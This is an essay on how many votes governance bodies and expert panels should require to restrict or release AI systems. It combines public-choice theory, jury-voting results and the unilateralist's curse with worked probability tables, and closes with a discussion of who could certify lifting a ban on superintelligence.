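This government would choose a threshold of seven. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, since neither the expected harm from decisions a person opposes nor the effort of reaching agreement is likely to jump at the halfway mark. They also expected groups to use different thresholds for different decisions, with stricter ones for decisions that could ruin someone.

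*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) applies this reasoning to states. According to a survey by Forethought, Posner and Sykes expect countries with similar interests to accept lower thresholds, because being outvoted harms them less. The survey also cites research showing that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity. Both points suggest that rival powers would demand a high threshold in an AI treaty.

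Enforcement is another reason for a high threshold. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli point out in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that nobody can force a sovereign country to carry out a decision it voted against. In their model, unanimity is therefore often the best rule.

Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory and suggest *quadratic voting*, in which members buy votes at a rising price. One vote might cost 1 credit, two votes 4 and three votes 9. A country with a lot to lose from one proposal could then spend heavily on that vote without having a veto over every proposal. They concede that the idea may be too unusual for organisations to adopt soon.

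Buchanan and Tullock assume that members don't know which side they will be on in future votes. The United States and China already know they have leading AI companies, so they would probably choose a threshold that suits them. The choice of threshold must also account for the harm that companies do while members negotiate. If that harm is large, the best threshold is lower.

### How many experts should it take?

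Members of an expert panel may all want to restrict dangerous systems and leave safe ones alone, but disagree about which systems are dangerous. The best threshold then depends on how often the experts are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose nine experts vote on whether an AI system is dangerous. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. One system in ten is dangerous, so before the vote the odds of danger are 1 to 9.

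A dangerous system gets a "dangerous" vote from each expert 70% of the time, and a safe one 30% of the time. Each such vote therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each "safe" vote divides them by the same number. If *k* experts vote "dangerous", 9 − *k* vote "safe", which leaves 2*k* − 9 multiplications after the opposing votes cancel. The panel should restrict the system when:

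(1/9) × (0.7/0.3)^(2*k* − 9) × (cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a needless restriction) > 1

If five experts vote "dangerous", the probability that the system is dangerous is only 21%, because dangerous systems are rare and the experts are often wrong. With six votes, it is 59%. The threshold should therefore be six votes if missing a dangerous system is as bad as restricting a safe one. It should be five if missing a dangerous system is 20 times as bad, four if it is 100 times as bad, and three if it is 500 times as bad.

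The table shows what each threshold would do to 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous.

| "Dangerous" votes needed | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems restricted | Best if a missed danger costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 23 | 0.7 to 3.9 times as much |
| 5 | 10 | 89 | 3.9 to 21 times |
| 4 | 3 | 243 | 21 to 114 times |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 483 | 114 to 622 times |

Lowering the threshold from four votes to three catches about two additional dangerous systems and restricts 240 additional safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to restrict a safe one. That is a value judgement, and AI experts have no special authority to make it. A legislature could set this ratio and leave the panel to judge the systems.

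The same formula applies to lifting a restriction. If four "dangerous" votes justify a restriction, the panel should lift it when no more than three of the nine experts still vote "dangerous", which means at least six vote "safe". Any given split of the votes leads to the same decision whether or not the system is currently restricted, so requiring four votes to impose a restriction and six to lift it does not favour the status quo.

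If a nine-member panel needed six votes either to impose or to lift a constraint, the existing rule would survive any five-to-four split. This bias toward the existing rule may be useful, but the fact that one kind of error does more harm than the other doesn't justify it by itself.

### Shared mistakes and strategic votes

The calculation treats each vote as independent evidence. If all nine experts rely on the same flawed test, their nine votes provide no more evidence than one. The probability of danger is then only 21% even after a unanimous "dangerous" vote, and 4.5% after a unanimous "safe" vote.

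Now suppose the experts rely on three laboratories, three experts to each, and always agree with their own laboratory. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as imposing a needless restriction, a warning from one laboratory is enough, so the threshold falls from four votes to three. If the two errors are equally bad, all three laboratories must agree, so the threshold rises from six votes to nine. A drafter should therefore count independent sources of evidence before experts. Paying for a second test may help more than adding members to the panel.

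Experts may also vote against their own findings. Suppose a company can release a system only if all nine experts vote "safe", and one expert's tests suggest danger. Her vote changes the result only if the other eight vote "safe". If those eight are voting honestly, the probability of danger is then about 0.03%, even counting her own tests. If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, she should still ignore her tests and vote "safe". If every expert reasons this way, they all vote "safe" whatever their tests show.

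Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in 1998. If a conviction must be unanimous, a juror with doubts may vote to convict because her vote matters only when everyone else votes to convict. They showed that juries can therefore convict innocent defendants more often under a unanimity rule than under majority rule.

The thresholds in the table avoid this problem if the experts agree on the cost ratio. At 100 to 1, an expert's vote changes the outcome only when exactly three of the other eight vote "dangerous". The panel should then restrict if her own tests suggest danger and not otherwise, so she has no reason to misreport her results. If she privately thinks the ratio should be 500 to 1, she may still exaggerate the danger. A panel can reduce this risk by having each expert submit written findings before seeing anyone else's.

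### Giving every reviewer a veto

Suppose five reviewers must all approve a release, and each independently objects to 10% of safe systems by mistake. The chance that none objects to a safe system is 0.9^5, or 59%, so they block 41% of safe releases. Ten reviewers would block 65%.

In return, very few dangerous systems get through. If each of the five reviewers independently misses 30% of them, all five will miss the same system about 0.2% of the time.

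| Objections needed to block a release | Safe releases blocked | Dangerous releases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 1% | 16% |

If one system in ten is dangerous, allowing a single veto is better than requiring two objections only when missing a danger is more than about 104 times as harmful as blocking a system needlessly. That ratio seems plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for a recruitment tool.

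*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same problem in reverse. If any one of several people can take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. Harmful actions then happen too often, even if everyone wants what is best for all. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm.

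If five companies can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. Giving each of five reviewers a veto replaces this bias towards release with a bias against it. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it.

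Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence or holding a majority vote. People who can't consult one another should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their models, a lone decision-maker should act if an action looks at all beneficial. If any of four people can act alone, each should act only if they estimate that the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. Reviewers with vetoes could likewise require stronger evidence before objecting, but a reviewer who requires too much will withhold a warning that the others need.

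This advice has a drawback, because some people who defied their colleagues were right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed the leak. They admit that history may not support their principle, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up that admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped mainly because earlier societies were too deferential. An AI company employee who publishes a warning also acts alone, and a rule meant to stop reckless releases shouldn't silence her.

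### Letting a minority start a review

Some rules let a minority start a process but not decide its outcome. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, cites the rules that let one-fifth of the members present in either chamber of Congress force a recorded vote and let four of the nine Supreme Court justices put a case on the court's agenda. Vermeule argues that such rules make majorities answer for their decisions in public.

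A majority may reverse what a minority has done. If a rule lets three members of a nine-member AI board pause a training run, the other six could end the pause the next morning. Vermeule therefore recommends rules like this for decisions that are hard to undo, such as publishing information. The board could let any three members order an outside test and publish the results. For a pause, it could set a minimum length, such as 60 days, or require the majority to wait for the test results before ending it.

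The formula supports a lower threshold for a pause than for a ban. Suppose a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a needless ban, and a needless pause does one-fifth as much as a needless ban. A missed danger is then 500 times as harmful as a needless pause, so three votes should be enough for a pause, rather than the four needed for a ban. This assumes the pause gives the panel enough time to find the danger and act.

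The same three members might order pause after pause to stop a project they dislike. A limit of one pause per system unless new evidence appears would prevent this, but somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was new.

### Making a constraint harder to lift

If releasing a model is irreversible, its developer has to win only one review. Suppose a dangerous model is restricted and a new panel of nine reviews it every year, with six "safe" votes needed for release. Each panel has a 2.5% chance of wrongly lifting the restriction. Over ten years, the chance that at least one panel does so is 23%.

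Requiring seven "safe" votes reduces the ten-year risk to 4%. A safe model then needs an average of 2.2 reviews before it is released, compared with 1.4 under the lower threshold. That delay may be worth accepting when a release could be dangerous and irreversible. The panel could also reduce the risk by considering earlier panels' findings.

A high threshold for lifting a constraint can also make a promise credible. A majority that adopted a testing rule may later be tempted to waive it for a popular model. Dal Bó (2002), in *Supermajority Voting Rules*, studies a similar temptation in monetary policy, where governments promise low inflation and later want to break the promise. He shows that a well-chosen supermajority rule makes a committee resist ordinary temptations but still lets it respond to a large shock. For example, if a waiver takes five of seven votes, it fails when four members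 want to waive a test for a popular chatbot but passes when six want to waive it for a model that could help end a pandemic.

Dal Bó also finds that a simple majority may choose to bind itself with a supermajority rule, because the middle member prefers the mix of commitment and flexibility it provides.

A higher threshold also protects mistakes, and Dziuda and Loeper found that members who expect to be stuck with a constraint may refuse to adopt it. Gilbert (2017) adds in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that entrenchment makes the changes that do pass smaller. In the seven-member council, with a rule of 20 in force, the strictest replacement that can pass is just under 90 if four votes are required, just under 60 if five are and just under 30 if six are. A body that entrenches a weak AI rule may therefore be able to strengthen it only in small steps.

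An expiry date makes supporters justify the constraint again with current evidence if they want to keep it. But a deadlock can then end the constraint, as it ended the American ban on some semi-automatic weapons, and a panel can make a mistake at each renewal. Expiry works best when a rule's effects are uncertain and a lapse would do little harm before members could restore the rule.

A *supermajority override* instead lets a larger body reverse a halt. Suppose any of the five reviewers above can block a release, and a board of nine can override them with six votes. If each board member is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the reviewers', the override cuts the share of safe releases blocked from 41% to 11% but raises the share of dangerous releases allowed from 0.2% to 2.8%.

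Requiring two objections in the first place does about as well without a second vote, blocking 8% of safe releases and allowing 3% of dangerous ones. An override is worth the trouble if the board has information that the reviewers lacked. It is harmful if the board's members have a financial interest in the release, because they will then be most willing to vote for an override when a halt is most expensive.

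### Is it fair to let a minority win?

A supermajority rule lets a minority block a change that most voters support. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. Schwartzberg objects that such rules fail to treat people's judgements with equal respect.

Schwartzberg also argues that supermajority rules are poorly suited to their modern purpose of restraining majorities and protecting minorities. The medieval church originally introduced a supermajority for electing popes to make decisions easier, because cardinals could not always reach unanimity. In the modern case, senators used the filibuster to block civil rights laws, which helped to keep a minority oppressed.

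Vermeule supports her in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*. He cites Anthony McGann's reply to Buchanan and Tullock that people harmed by existing rules need a low threshold to change those rules. People exposed to a dangerous AI system that no law restricts are in that position.

The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend supermajorities on the grounds that they produce good rules. *Pragmatic Defense of Originalism* argues that the US Constitution deserves to prevail over ordinary laws because it had to win broad support. They would see no strong reason to give it priority if a simple majority had enacted it. They also think that a rule that is hard to repeal makes its authors more careful and impartial, since they can't know who will benefit from it decades later. A reviewer for Law & Liberty found them perhaps too confident about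 this last point.

The Constitution had broad support among the people who could vote on it, but women and enslaved people could not. A supermajority shows broad support only within the group that votes. If nine-tenths of AI companies approve a testing rule, that is weak evidence that the rule protects the public.

In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, Rappaport responds to the objection that supermajority rules are unequal. A supermajority rule counts every person's vote the same way, but it treats the two options unequally, and that requires a reason.

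Schwartzberg accepts that there is sometimes a reason to require more than a simple majority. Juries need one to convict because it is worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. An expert panel judging whether an AI system is dangerous resembles a jury, since it answers a factual question and one mistake may be much worse than the other. But the comparison doesn't determine whether more votes should be needed to restrict the company, which would protect it like a defendant, or to release the system, which would protect the people exposed to it.

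Schwartzberg's argument for majority rule is stronger when a legislature decides how much risk the public should accept, because that is not a factual question. One way to respect both arguments is for the legislature to choose the cost ratio by simple majority and for the expert panel to use the resulting unequal thresholds.

### Who could lift a ban on superintelligence?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it.

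As a decision rule, the statement makes the ban the default and gives scientists and the public a veto over lifting it, but it doesn't set a threshold for either group. If "broad" means 90% of 2,000 scientists, 201 of them can keep the ban in place. If it means two-thirds, keeping the ban takes 667.

It also doesn't define who counts as a scientist. Suppose 600 of 1,000 AI researchers work for companies, and 90% of them think superintelligence would be safe. Of the other 400, 40% agree. Support is then 70% if everyone votes and 40% if company researchers have no vote. Excluding company researchers would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also remove many of the people who know most about the systems. Counting their votes may skew the result, because people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the skills to carry it out, as Bostrom and colleagues point out.

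What the scientists must agree on also matters. A 2026 declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but changes the required consensus from superintelligence "will" be built safely to it "can" be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a particular company will follow it. The earlier wording is therefore stricter, and it requires them to predict how companies and governments will behave.

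Somebody must then certify that both conditions hold, and neither text specifies who. A legislature could do it, but a majority that wanted superintelligence might declare a consensus that didn't exist. An independent scientific panel would be harder to pressure, though whoever appointed its members would have a lot of influence over the result. A referendum would show the public's agreement more clearly than an opinion poll, because a poll's result can depend on its wording. The institute's own polling found 64% support for the ban, but that doesn't show what people would want after scientists declared superintelligence safe.

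Raising the threshold can't make up for weak evidence. Suppose the panel of nine, each right 70% of the time, votes on whether to lift the ban, and the probability of danger beforehand is again 10%. If all nine vote "safe", the probability of danger falls to about 1 in 18,450. That may still be too high if a mistake could kill everyone, and no threshold is stricter than unanimity. If each expert were right 90% of the time, seven "safe" votes out of nine would reduce the probability to about 1 in 531,000. Better tests would reduce the risk more than a stricter voting rule, provided the experts make their mistakes independently.

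Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, doubts that researchers could produce such evidence. In an exchange described in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he did not see how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasts "until proven safe". He also feared that enforcing it would take a global body with unchecked power. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for a permanent ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement and had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. Including a way to lift a constraint may therefore not make it more acceptable.

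Supporters replied that a statement of principle doesn't need a full procedure. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who also signed, thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim is to make the risk acceptably low. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a law would need definitions, and a company that wanted to build superintelligence would challenge any vague ones.

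A law would also have to account for other countries. If five countries each certify the conditions for themselves, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding them met, there is a 41% chance that at least one lifts its ban too soon. A joint certifier would avoid this, but the countries would first have to agree on how it votes.
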